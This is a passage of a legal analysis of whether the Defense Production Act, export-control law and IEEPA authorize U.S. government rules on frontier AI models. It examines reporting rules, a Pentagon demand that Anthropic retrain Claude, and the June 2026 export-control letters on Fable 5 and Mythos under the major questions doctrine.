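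The government's case for such a rule begins with section 705, which lets the President "require such reports", and the rule required reports. The 2003 amendment refers to the "capabilities" of industry, which include how many companies can train a frontier model, on what hardware, and how well they protect the model weights from theft. The act's declaration of policy (U.S. Code, 2023) also gives some support for a continuing duty. Under it, agencies that buy for the national defense should "continuously assess" whether domestic industry can meet production needs, in peacetime as well as in emergencies. Officials should also use the act to reduce the country's vulnerability to terrorism, which gives some support for asking whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

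Mehra accepts that section 705 is broadly worded but stresses that the information collected must serve the enforcement or administration of the DPA itself. In Mehra's view, the act exists to keep critical goods and services available, and AI was not in short supply. The order also addressed fraud, bias and lost jobs, which have little to do with defense production. Mehra concludes that officials seemed to want the reports mainly as groundwork for future regulation. If so, the rule has a serious problem, because gathering facts for a future AI law is not administering the DPA.

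Mehra identifies the right test, but the evidence is weak. The passages about fraud and lost jobs come from the opening sections of an order that also dealt with immigration and housing. The reporting section had its own stated purpose, the "continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI", including for national defense and critical infrastructure. A lawyer could call that a pretext, but it connects the reports to what the act is for.

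Mehra also thinks courts would probably let the President make AI companies disclose security vulnerabilities if he framed the order as a response to foreign threats. The brief even suggests that he could require developers to train their models to counter cyberattacks. An order to train a model differently is far more intrusive than a request for a report, and nothing in section 705 supports such an order.

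A court that took the limit seriously might uphold some of the questions and not others. Those about computing power, ownership of the weights and protection against theft look like the questions in an ordinary industry study. Questions about safety test results are a harder case. The government could argue that a military that relies on a model needs to know how it fails, and that a model's hacking ability is itself a defense capability. A developer that sells nothing to the government could answer that the results mostly concern risks to the public.

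Section 705 also has a little-noticed requirement that officials first define the scope and purpose of an inquiry and make sure that no federal agency already has adequate data. Quarterly reports with open-ended follow-up questions do not fit this requirement well. The more data developers hand over voluntarily, the harder it is for the department to show that it needs to compel the rest.

Section 705's confidentiality clause makes it difficult to use the reports as a public safety regime. If a company asks for confidential treatment, officials may not publish the information unless the President decides that withholding it is contrary to the interest of the national defense. A rule that made developers publish their safety tests would need another statute. The government can cite this limit against the charge that section 705 would let officials regulate the whole industry by demanding disclosure.

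The reporting rule therefore has the best textual support of the three AI rules. If a court treated it as a major question, the government could cite an express power to require reports from any person, and the dispute would be over how far that power extends into safety. The legally safest version would be a periodic survey about capability and security, with the defense reason for each question written down beforehand.

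### Supplying a model to the Pentagon

Anthropic's contract with the Defense Department did not allow the department to use Claude, the company's model, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed that all of the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use" within 180 days. On February 24 he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act unless the company accepted the department's terms by that Friday.

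Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, wrote the next day that the legal answer depends on what the government demands. It could demand the existing Claude without the contractual restrictions, or it could demand that Anthropic retrain Claude to remove the safety restrictions from the model itself.

Both demands go beyond the ordinary use of the priority power, which would only put the department ahead of Anthropic's other customers. Section 101 expressly authorizes putting defense orders first. Ward worries that the major questions doctrine could stall even a mobilization for war, and imagines defense contractors suing over an order to build new weapons before older ones. Such a suit is possible, and the sums would be enormous, but the contractors should lose because the doctrine requires clear authorization and section 101 provides it.

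If the department only wants different contract terms, the text gives both sides an argument. The government can argue that the product is the same, with the same weights and abilities, and that the President may allocate services "upon such conditions" as he chooses. Anthropic can argue that the restrictions are part of the service and that it doesn't sell Claude to anyone without them. Commerce Department regulations let a company reject a priority order for "an item not supplied", or from a buyer who will not meet its "regularly established terms of sale or payment", unless Commerce directs otherwise. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power arguably gives the government the stronger case.

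The government's position looks weaker than that. Officials have used the allocation power to distribute scarce resources, and the department already had access to Claude. The power to make a company accept a contract is also limited, since the President has it only "for the purpose of assuring such priority". Anthropic was refusing to sell on the department's terms, not refusing to give it priority, and the statute does not plainly let the President write those terms.

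Even so, this demand might survive, because a court could well decide that an order for an existing product raises no major question and simply choose the better reading of the statute.

Retraining is different because the government would be using the act to decide what the product is. The government could argue that the President may require or allocate services, that the act defines "services" to include the development of a "critical technology item", and that retraining Claude is such development. Rozenshtein doubts that courts would accept this, especially given the major questions doctrine. He quotes Baker, who notes that the Federal Emergency Management Agency and the Department of Homeland Security believe they can make companies accept orders for things they do not normally produce, but says that if Congress meant this, "it ought to be clearly stated in the law".

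The best precedent for the broad view is from 2020, when President Trump used section 101 to direct General Motors to produce ventilators. The statute requires only that a company be "capable" of the work, and General Motors was. But it had already started on the project with a ventilator manufacturer, and it never challenged the order in court. The government also didn't ask it to change its cars. One unchallenged emergency order is weak support for a general power to redesign products, and in the tariff case Roberts gave little weight to a single limited court ruling about an earlier President's tariff.

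The doctrine therefore matters much more to the demand for retraining. A court would probably see that demand as implying a power to redesign any product the military wants, and would then require clear authorization. The government's argument relies on a definition inside another definition, which is not clear authorization even if a judge finds the government's reading slightly better.

Rozenshtein compares this with the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. In one case, a magistrate judge in New York refused, reasoning that the government wanted the court to "give it authority that Congress chose not to confer". The government would start from a stronger position under the DPA, because the FBI was relying on the All Writs Act, a procedural law that fills gaps in courts' powers. Forced retraining would also raise a free speech question, since Anthropic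 could argue that its training choices express its values.

The two demands may be hard to separate. A model trained to refuse certain requests will keep refusing them after the contract changes, so "any lawful use" could require a different version of the model. Developers often keep internal versions with fewer trained refusals for testing. An order for one of these versions would not require new training, but the company does not sell them to anyone. The regulation favors the company because it lets a supplier decline to provide an item it does not supply. However, the word "capable" in the statute and the Commerce Department's power to override the regulation's default favor the government.

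None of this would let the government seize the weights. The original act had a separate title for requisitioning property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953 and repealed the title in 2009. The government still has the powers to buy first and to allocate. The department never issued the order and instead labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk". Rozenshtein expected a company facing a formal order to comply under protest, because refusal is a crime, and to ask a court to suspend the order within days.

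### Withholding a model from the public

On Monday, September 14, 2026, President Trump claimed that existing law already covers AI threats, after industry leaders had spent the weekend voicing concern about misuse of the technology. KSL's *Trump says US has tools to keep AI safe* reported him saying that the country already had guardrails to regulate and prosecute AI companies. Four days later, *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency* (Phillips, 2026) reported that Trump counted the DPA among the government's existing powers, and that experts warned such tools were untested against frontier models.

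The claim that the Defense Production Act clearly authorizes AI rules is largely right for reports and priority orders. The power to stop a model's release is less clear, because it would have to come from the word "allocate", and courts owe no deference to the President's own reading of that word.

Allocating something to one user means withholding it from another. When the government reserved copper for shell casings during the Korean War, makers of kitchen pans went without. The Commerce Department's regulations describe allocation orders that make a company stop producing an item, or that forbid the use of a material. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Delegates Defense Production Act Authority* (2026), in July Trump authorized the commerce secretary to restrict exports of critical minerals that recyclers can recover from products such as magnets and lithium-ion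 batteries. The announcement does not name the section of the Act, but allocation seems the most likely basis, and the restrictions would keep goods from willing buyers abroad.

In these cases, though, the government withheld goods so that more important users would have enough. The White House justified the mineral restrictions by citing the country's reliance on imports and the risk that supplies would fail. A release licence would keep a model from the public because officials thought it dangerous, and nobody else would get more of it. The Commerce Department's regulations reflect the traditional purpose by reserving allocation for cases where supply falls short of defense needs, or where relying on priority orders would cause severe and prolonged disruption. They also rule out rationing at the retail level. An agency's long-held view can still persuade a court after *Loper Bright*, and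 here it would count against the government.

Section 101(b) is a more serious obstacle. It bars the President from using section 101 to "control the general distribution of any material in the civilian market" unless he finds that the material is scarce, critical and essential to the national defense, and that the government could not otherwise meet defense needs without dislocating the civilian market enough to cause appreciable hardship. The Congressional Research Service's summary of the act treats these findings as a condition on every use of Title I, but the text requires them only for control of the civilian market. A release licence is that kind of control. Because the findings concern shortage, a President could not honestly make them for a model that its developer is eager to sell to everyone.

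Congress added this limit deliberately. Early in the Korean War, the government had wide control over civilian goods, including meat. In 1953 Congress kept the priority and allocation powers for defense production but generally ended their use in the civilian market, except in cases of shortage. A court could therefore reject a rule requiring a licence to release a model without relying on the major questions doctrine, much as the Supreme Court rejected the tobacco rule because it conflicted with Congress's earlier decisions.

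The government's best answer relies on a difference in wording. Section 101(b) requires the President to make findings before controlling the distribution of any "material", while the allocation power covers "materials, services, and facilities". A 1991 law added services to the allocation power and to a similar limit in the part of section 101 about energy, but did not change section 101(b). On this reading, the President needs no findings to control who may use a model that runs on its developer's own servers, because providing such a model is a service.

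The argument has reasonable support in the text, but it would let the President control the general distribution of every service in the economy, from banking to phone calls, without the special findings he would need to control the distribution of bolts. In a 2020 order on medical supplies, Trump made the section 101(b) findings for health resources generally and described the materials in question as "including applicable services". The argument also fails for a developer that publishes its weights, because the act's definition of materials includes products and technical information.

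A judge who asks for clear authorization would easily conclude that the act does not provide it. The government would be claiming the power to decide which AI products Americans can use, and its claim would depend on one word that Congress did not insert in 1991. Barrett's approach leads to the same result, because a reader who knew the act's history would not expect an omission to grant so much power.

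The priority power could support a milder measure, such as an order that a developer give federal agencies and power companies access to a new model before anyone else, so that they could fix their security flaws. But a developer can usually supply software to one customer first without delaying the others. The measure would give defenders a head start only if everyone else had to wait, and to require that wait the government would again have to argue that the word "allocate" authorizes it.

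### An act that is about to expire

Most of these powers may soon lapse. GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reported that the President had signed a stopgap funding law, which runs to December 11, 2026. ASA's *Congress Advances Stopgap Funding Bill Through December 11* lists the DPA among the laws that the stopgap extends, and Phillips's report in September also gave December as the expiry date. As of December 5, Congress does not appear to have renewed the act for longer.

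The act has lapsed before. Mehra recounts that Congress let it expire in September 1990 and that it was not in force during the Gulf War. President George H. W. Bush used an executive order to imitate some of its provisions. An AI rule would be harder to impose that way because it would have to bind private companies.

Section 705 might outlast the rest of the Defense Production Act because it lets the President collect information while the act is in effect and "for a period of two years thereafter". But the act's general expiry clause also covers section 705, and the Congressional Research Service lists only a few provisions as exempt from that clause. Even if the two-year period applied, the information would have to serve the enforcement or administration of an act that had mostly ended. The period might let the Commerce Department finish old inquiries, but it would be a poor basis for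 a new reporting duty.

The main renewal bill, the DPA Modernization Act of 2026, would extend the Defense Production Act to September 2031 but narrow Title I. The President could use the priority powers only to deal with a national emergency he had declared, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. Under this version, Hegseth could not have threatened to use Title I against Anthropic over a contract dispute unless the President had first declared an emergency that the order would address. A draft amendment posted by the House Rules Committee (2026) in June would also limit any control of the civilian market to one year, with a possible 180-day extension. A House committee approved the bill 41 to 0 in April, but according to the Congressional Research Service, no senator had introduced a matching bill by mid-August.

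Ward recommends that the Defense Department tell Congress exactly how it expects to use the act, so that Congress can revise any wording too vague to survive the major questions doctrine. Officials who want AI rules could follow the same advice. Adding a sentence to the act about reports on advanced AI models would end most of the argument over section 705, and proposing one about retraining models would force Congress to decide whether it wants the President to have the power to order it.

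If Congress instead renews the act with its present wording, government lawyers will probably argue that it knew about the 2023 order and the threat to Anthropic and accepted that the act covers AI. The argument has some force for reporting rules, since the executive branch had openly used section 705 for that purpose. It has very little force for retraining orders or release licences. No President has imposed either under the DPA, so Congress would have had no established practice to approve.

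## Whether export-control and emergency laws clearly authorize limits on AI models

The executive branch has already imposed something close to a release licence, but it used the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) rather than the DPA. ECRA is the better basis in two ways. It was written to license exports, so officials don't have to read a licensing power into a word like the DPA's "allocate". It also has no expiration date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*. Its weakness is that it covers exports, so the restriction depended on the Commerce Department treating a foreigner's conversation with a chatbot as an export, which it did for eighteen days in June 2026.

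### The June letters

On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of Mythos with safeguards meant to stop people from using it for attacks. The company had held Mythos back from wide release after warning about its hacking abilities. A person close to the company said that the government had helped test Fable and approved its release, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a Reuters report in iTnews.

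Officials soon changed their minds. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) recounts that an Amazon researcher reported a "jailbreak", a way around the safeguards, and that Amazon's chief executive passed the report to the administration. An official quoted in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) said the administration turned to export controls after it tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release.

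In a letter that reached Anthropic on June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required the company to get a licence before any "export, re-export, or transfer (in-country)" of Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to a foreign national anywhere in the world. The requirement covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, but not lawful permanent residents. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties.

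Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality on such short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. The company said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had seen evidence only of a narrow technique that exposed minor, already known flaws, and that other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak.

The department eased the controls in two stages. On June 26 Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" to let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Quartz (2026) put the number at roughly 100 companies and federal agencies. These partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees no longer needed a licence. Lutnick also noted in the letter that Anthropic had committed to work with the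 government on "protocols and standards and releases" (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). On June 30 the administration lifted the controls on both models (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026).

### The two provisions Lutnick cited

Lutnick relied on section 4817(b)(1) of ECRA and section 744.22 of the department's export regulations, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

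Section 4817 of the US Code, *Requirements to identify and control the export of emerging and foundational technologies*, requires the President to run a regular process with the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State Departments to identify emerging and foundational technologies that are "essential to the national security of the United ...". The commerce secretary then controls their export and may use "interim controls". The statute's example of an interim control is informing a person that an export needs a licence, which is what an "is informed" letter does. Congress has therefore clearly authorized the letter as a tool.

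Section 4817 allows such letters only for technology that the interagency process has already identified, and that process must include a public comment period. On June 18, two Republican and two Democratic members of the House asked Lutnick whether his department had completed the process before acting and, if not, on what basis he could skip it (*Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Although the government could argue that "interim" implies speed and that nobody can run a comment period while a jailbreak is circulating, the statute attaches interim controls to technology "identified" under the process. Lawyers read it that way from the start. In *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls* (2018), Akin Gump described the law as effectively requiring a regular interagency process.

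Section 4817 requires officials to consider how far the technology has developed abroad, how controls would affect its development in the United States, and whether controls would keep it from spreading. The process is meant to have officials weigh points like Anthropic's complaint that other public models could find the same flaws. If the department skipped this process, section 4817 cannot support the letter on any reading, and a judge would not need the major questions doctrine to reach that conclusion.

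Section 744.22 avoids that problem because it requires no prior identification. It lets the department tell a company that it needs a licence for specific exports of any item under the regulations if there is an "unacceptable risk" that the item will end up with military intelligence users in certain countries. The department has often sent similar letters about chips and chipmaking equipment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that these letters usually name particular customers in China and often come before a public rule. The Anthropic letter was unusual because it was so broad and because the thing it restricted never left Anthropic's servers.

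### Whether a model is "technology"

ECRA covers commodities, software and technology. It defines technology to include information, tangible or intangible, that is "necessary for the development, production or use" of an item. The recipe for a steel alloy and the drawings for a jet engine are both technology in this sense.

The department's regulations include the word "models", but it means an engineer's model of a thing, not an AI model such as Claude. The word appears in a note listing the forms that technology can take, which is reproduced in DTSA's *Technology Definitions*, a Pentagon page. Its place between diagrams and formulae shows the intended meaning, and Mayer Brown traces the word to 1996 at the latest. Government lawyers could still cite it, but it is weak support for limits on AI models.

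Model weights fit the export laws much better. Nobody can run a model without its weights, so they are information necessary for its use in the plainest sense. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls them the cleanest fit.

The Biden administration used that reading in its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which put the weights of some advanced models on the list of controlled items. The control covered only weights that developers kept private, from models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in Biden's reporting order. The rule also capped exports of AI chips. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule because it "stifled American innovation". In June 2026 both Mayer Brown and Reddie still wrote that the department was not enforcing the control on weights.

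The Diffusion Rule had several legal advantages over the June letter. It controlled a file, the model's weights, and sending that file to a server in another country is an export in the ordinary sense. The department published the control with a technical threshold, so a developer could tell in advance whether it applied. But the rule would have done nothing about the problem that worried officials in June, because a person who uses Fable through a website never receives the weights.

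Rozenshtein suggests that the regulations could reach those users through the model's answers. If Fable writes working code for a cyberattack, the answer might be information necessary to develop or use an item that the regulations control, such as software for breaking into computers. The answer travels to the user, so something would clearly have left the country. This is the government's most promising theory, and it would justify a licence requirement for particular kinds of answer. But *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, in the Harvard Law Review, points out that Lutnick's June letter named the two models as the controlled items and did not identify any controlled product that their answers might help someone build. A licence requirement for exploit code also would not cover a lawyer in Toronto who asks for a summary of a contract.

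Cremean (2025), in *AI Export Controls*, notes that Congress drafted the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) broadly with new technologies in mind, which helps the government argue that the statute covers AI models. In 2018 the Commerce Department listed AI among the fields it might control, but it then used the power sparingly. By Cremean's account, its controls on AI software before 2026 were narrow and aimed at niche products. One, from January 2020, covered a type of software for analysing aerial and satellite images.

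### Whether answering a prompt is an export

Even if a model is technology, the department still has to show that Anthropic exports the model when the model answers a question. Under 50 U.S.C. § 4801, an export "includes" sending an item out of the country "in any manner" and releasing technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States, which lawyers call a deemed export.

The two parts matter because the June letter covered users abroad and foreign nationals at home. A programmer in Montreal who uses Fable sends a prompt to a server, probably in the United States, and gets text back, while the model stays on the server. Government lawyers would stress that "includes" leaves room for other kinds of export and that "in any manner" is extremely broad. A challenger would answer that an item still has to go somewhere, whatever the manner.

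The text supports the government less when the user is a foreign national in San Jose, because the definition requires a "release or transfer of technology or source code". The Harvard Law Review essay cites a 2016 rule in which the department explained that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that theoretical or potential access isn't one either. A Fable user sees neither the weights nor the source code. But Anthropic's foreign engineers who work directly with the weights have received technology by any ordinary standard, so the letter was soundest as applied to them. As Rozenshtein observes, that part of the letter might also have locked out the researchers who could fix the safeguards.

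In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had already told companies that using software in the cloud is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown reports that industry has relied on these opinions widely and that they are still on the department's website. Even after *Loper Bright*, the opinions could help persuade a court that the letter was wrong.

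The cloud opinions do not bind the department permanently, and its lawyers would say that nobody in 2014 was thinking about a model that writes cyberattacks. But the opinions are hard to set aside because Congress wrote the definition of "export" into law in 2018, four years after the last one. According to Akin Gump's summary, the new statute codified long-standing department policies. If Congress adopted the department's understanding of a deemed export, that understanding included the cloud opinions. O'Connor made a similar argument about the FDA's decades of disclaiming authority over tobacco, though that history was much longer and Congress had paid more attention to it.

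The government's lawyers would probably rely most on distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. They would argue that enough access to a model therefore amounts to a transfer of the technology. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, of distilling Claude. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a report that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might copy it in this way, but the report had a single source, and Anthropic said the government never raised the issue.

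The Harvard Law Review essay answers with an analogy to object code, the machine-readable form of a program. A skilled engineer can sometimes recover source code from object code, yet the regulations do not treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. The analogy is weaker for users abroad, because sending object code across the border is an ordinary export of software. For those users, a better objection is that a few questions from one customer do not copy a model. A licence requirement aimed at distillation would cover accounts that send millions of queries, but the letter applied to even a single query.

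The government could also cite ECRA's statement of policy, which calls for officials to identify critical technologies and regulate their release to foreign persons "regardless of the nature of the underlying transaction". It could argue that selling access to an AI model is a transaction, so the fact that it is sold by subscription should not matter. But there must still be a release, and the quoted phrase only describes how one might come about, through a sale, an investment or a joint venture.

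The department's regulations do not control software or technology that is already available to the public. The Harvard Law Review essay suggests this exception might cover Fable, which Anthropic had offered to hundreds of millions of people. If using Fable is a release of the model, Anthropic had released it to nearly anyone who wanted it, which looks a lot like publishing. If using Fable is not a release, there was nothing to license. The government could reply that the model was never public because Anthropic's terms of service restrict what customers may do with it. That reply may defeat the exception, but it would not show that access is an export.

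In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would amend ECRA to let the department regulate remote access to controlled items. Rozenshtein says the House thought this was necessary because export controls have not traditionally covered foreign use of American software online. Mayer Brown still described the bill as pending at the end of June, when the June letters were no longer in effect.

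One house's vote in 2026 is poor evidence of what Congress meant when it passed ECRA in 2018. But because the bill would amend ECRA itself on the disputed point, it is stronger evidence of a gap in the statute than the FRONTIER Act is.

### A worldwide limit under a rule about named countries

The military-intelligence rule lists the countries it covers, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but the June letter applied to foreign nationals from every country. The regulations count a release to a Canadian in California as an export to Canada, which is not on the list.

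The best defense of the letter is that the rule depends on the risk of diversion, and diversion can start anywhere. A Chinese intelligence officer might use a front company in Singapore or borrow the login of a student in Berlin, so a licence requirement limited to China would be easy to evade. Mythos's capabilities give the department some factual support for this argument.

But if the risk that any user might pass something on were enough, the list of countries would mean nothing. The rule also refers to "specific" exports, and a ban on exports to every foreigner in the world is not specific. Mayer Brown calls the worldwide use of this rule "without precedent". The June 26 letter makes the original harder to defend. After looking more closely at diversion risks, the department cleared about 100 organizations and their foreign employees, which is much closer to how such letters normally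 work.

Another power in ECRA would have better addressed the stated concern. Besides exports, the statute lets the President control Americans' support for foreign military intelligence services, and the Commerce Department's regulations under that power cover services as well as goods. An order forbidding Anthropic to serve Russian or Chinese military intelligence would not depend on whether a prompt is an export. Anthropic would have to look for those users, but the order would not affect Canadian users.

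### The emergency statute as an alternative

IEEPA applies more easily to remote use. A foreign customer's subscription is plausibly property in which a foreign national has an interest, so the President could block it. The Treasury Department, which runs sanctions under the act, already bars Americans from providing certain cloud-based services to Russia. The tariff ruling would not be much of an obstacle, since the President would be blocking transactions rather than taxing them.

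IEEPA requires a declared emergency. The Harvard Law Review essay discusses using Executive Order 13873, in which Trump declared one in 2019 over foreign adversaries exploiting weaknesses in American communications technology. That order fits badly because it concerns what comes into the country, but a President could declare a new emergency over the misuse of AI models.

The more serious obstacle is the Berman Amendment, an exemption Congress added in 1988. It denies the President power to regulate, directly or indirectly, the export of "information or informational materials" in any format, a category that covers almost everything a chatbot produces.

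The Treasury Department reads IEEPA's exemption for informational materials as protecting only material that already exists at the time of the transaction, such as a finished film but not one made to order. Since a model composes each answer on request, officials would say that the exemption doesn't apply. The statute doesn't contain that limit, and courts no longer owe Treasury's reading deference. In 2020, two federal trial courts found that the exemption probably barred the first Trump administration from using IEEPA to shut down TikTok, because a ban would indirectly regulate the videos that people shared there. Those videos existed before anyone watched them, so the rulings would help an AI company but wouldn't settle its case.

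The government itself has recently relied on IEEPA's exemption. In a lawsuit over sanctions on the International Criminal Court's prosecutor, the ACLU's *Amended Complaint* (2025) objects that a ban on "services" to him covers protected speech despite the exemption. The Justice Department answered in the *Government's Reply In Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2025) that the ban must be read together with the exemption, and that the plaintiffs had not shown the ban would restrict them. Having taken that position on legal advice, the government would have some trouble arguing that IEEPA lets the President cut off an AI service that answers questions.

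The exemption also bears on the June letter, although Lutnick did not cite IEEPA. Section 4817 forbids the secretary to use that section to control technology described in IEEPA's list of exemptions. The Harvard Law Review essay calls the exemption a limit that the export regulations lack, which is true of the regulations in general but not of controls under section 4817. If Fable or its answers are informational materials, the exemption defeats the first of Lutnick's two grounds, but not the second, the military-intelligence rule.

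### The customer that sued

Anthropic never challenged the letter in court, but one of its customers did on June 23. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers, employs Canadian developers who work from Canada. It lost access to Fable along with everyone else and called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). It asked a federal court in Washington, D.C., to set the letter aside and said it would seek an order blocking enforcement while the case proceeds.

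MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports Legion's claims that the department exceeded its powers under ECRA and IEEPA and violated the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how agencies must act. TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* recounts the argument in Legion's complaint that no existing export classification covers access to a model in the cloud. Legion also argued in the complaint that the models were informational materials, and noted that Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply.

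Published accounts of the complaint do not mention the major questions doctrine. Legion could still have raised it later, as part of its claim that the letter went beyond what ECRA authorizes. Because Legion wanted an urgent order, it had good reason to begin with the department's own opinions, which a judge can read in an afternoon.

No judge ruled on any of this. Legion dropped the suit after access to the models returned, as confirmed by a notice from its lawyers, Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Because no court has rejected the department's theory, a future secretary could use it again.

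### Where the doctrine would change the result

The letter combined several restrictions, and a court could rule differently on each. The major questions doctrine matters most where the statutory text plausibly, but not clearly, supports the government.

| What the licence covers | Ordinary interpretation | What the doctrine adds |
|---|---|---|
| Sending model weights abroad | Authorized, since a file of technology leaves the country | Nothing, because the text is already clear |
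| Foreign employees who work with the weights | Probably authorized as a release of technology | Little |
| Foreign users abroad who send prompts | Doubtful, and probably not authorized | A demand for clarity that the government very likely fails |
| Foreign nationals in the United States who send prompts | Not authorized, because they receive neither technology nor source code | Nothing, because the government has already lost |
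| American users at home | Not authorized, because there is no export | Nothing |

Users abroad are the largest group for whom the answer is unsettled. A judge who gave weight to the words "in any manner" and the risk of distillation might find the government's reading slightly better. The licence requirement would then survive ordinary statutory interpretation, at least where the department could show a real risk of diversion to a listed country, but it would fail if the major questions doctrine applied.

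Whether the question is major is a close call. Several of the usual warning signs are missing, since licensing exports is the department's ordinary work and the letter covered two products of one company. But under the reading behind the letter, a foreign customer's use of any American program that runs in the cloud, from tax software to video games, would count as an export whenever the department chose to control the program. Mayer Brown warns that the same reasoning could extend these controls to a wide range of business that has always been outside them. Roberts judged the Clean Power Plan partly by how far the EPA's reading could extend, and a court that did the same here would probably find the question major, especially since the department had said the opposite since 2009.

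Barrett's version of the doctrine leads to a similar conclusion. ECRA does give some signs that Congress expected bold action on new technologies, such as the provision on interim controls, and these play the same role as the park tickets on the counter in her babysitter example. But the department's past practice, which corresponds to the babysitter's earlier trips, points the other way, because the department had never required a licence for remote use and had told companies in writing that they didn't need one.

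If it became law, the Remote Access Security Act would remove most of this dispute because it would expressly address remote access. It would not cure the other defects in the June letter. The department would still have to follow the interagency process before using section 4817, or else connect its worldwide licence to military intelligence users in the countries its own rule names.

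## Whether a national-security rationale avoids the doctrine

In the June letter, the Commerce Department relied on the risk that Anthropic's models would reach foreign military intelligence services. If a developer challenged a similar order under the major questions doctrine, government lawyers would almost certainly answer that the doctrine does not apply to national security. Their argument would have four steps:

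1. The Constitution gives the President powers of his own over foreign affairs and defense.
2. Congress therefore gives him broad discretion when it legislates on those subjects.
3. Courts should therefore read such statutes as written, without demanding special clarity.
4. A rule on frontier AI is a measure of this kind.

The argument that a national-security rationale avoids the doctrine comes mostly from Justice Kavanaugh. He made it in a solo concurrence in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), a nondelegation case about the fees that subsidize phone and internet service in poor and rural areas. He wrote that the major questions doctrine has no role in "national security or foreign policy contexts", because there it "does not reflect ordinary congressional intent". Eight months later he developed the point in his tariff dissent, which Justices Thomas and Alito joined.

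The President's national-security powers, and the wide discretion Congress often gives him abroad, provide little support for a rule about what an American company may offer to Americans.

### What the President can do without a statute

The Constitution makes the President commander in chief and lets him negotiate treaties and nominate ambassadors. Scholars disagree about whether he also has a broader, unlisted power over foreign relations. In the tariff case, Chief Justice Roberts accepted that the President has some foreign-affairs powers that do not depend on Congress.

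Congress also has powers over national security and foreign affairs, including the powers to raise armies, declare war and regulate commerce with foreign nations, and these matter more to AI companies. In the tariff case the government conceded that the President could not impose peacetime tariffs on his own authority. It would probably have to concede the same about most AI rules, because a ban on exporting model weights regulates foreign commerce and a licensing requirement for releasing a model in the United States regulates domestic commerce.

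*Youngstown*, the 1952 steel seizure case, shows how little the President can do to American industry under his own constitutional powers. The government relied on those powers, including his command of the armed forces, and argued that a strike would endanger the troops in Korea. The Defense Production Act (DPA), then less than two years old, had a procedure for taking private property, but the government considered it too slow.

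In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, Justice Hugo Black wrote for the Court that the President's power as commander in chief does not let him take over private property to keep a labor dispute from halting production. Ward cites the case as proof that the President cannot use the Defense Production Act to seize steel mills, but Truman had not relied on that act, and the ruling was about what he could do without a statute.

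Lawyers now cite Justice Robert Jackson's concurrence in the steel case more often than Black's opinion. Jackson argued that the President's power is greatest when Congress has authorized his action, uncertain when Congress is silent, and smallest when he defies Congress. He treated Truman's order as defiance because Congress had decided in 1947 not to let presidents seize plants in labor disputes. Jackson also warned that the President's command of the army does not extend to the country's industries.

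Truman's need for steel during the Korean War was as strong a security rationale as any government is likely to have for an AI rule in peacetime, but he still needed a statute to seize the mills. A President who wanted to license or requisition a language model would need one too. The President's constitutional powers matter more for the government's own use of AI, such as which models the armed forces adopt.

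### How broadly Congress delegates

Congress has given presidents wide discretion abroad since the 1790s. In 1794 it let George Washington impose an embargo on shipping while Congress was out of session. In the 1930s it let President Roosevelt ban arms sales to Bolivia and Paraguay, which were at war with each other. The Supreme Court upheld that law in *United States v. Curtiss-Wright Export Corp.* (1936) and noted that statutes on foreign relations often leave a matter to the President's judgment. In a 1965 passport case, the Court said Congress must "paint with a brush broader" in foreign affairs than in domestic ones.

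Modern presidents generally rely on very broad statutes, above all the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), when they use economic measures for national security. *The National Security Consequences of the Major Questions Doctrine* (Meyer and Sitaraman 2023) describes how these measures have become a substitute for fighting, partly because war between nuclear powers is so dangerous. After the September 11 attacks, the Treasury Department used its sanctions and banking powers to cut terrorists off from global finance. The Obama administration used sanctions to push Iran into a nuclear agreement, and the Biden administration used them against Russia after it invaded Ukraine.

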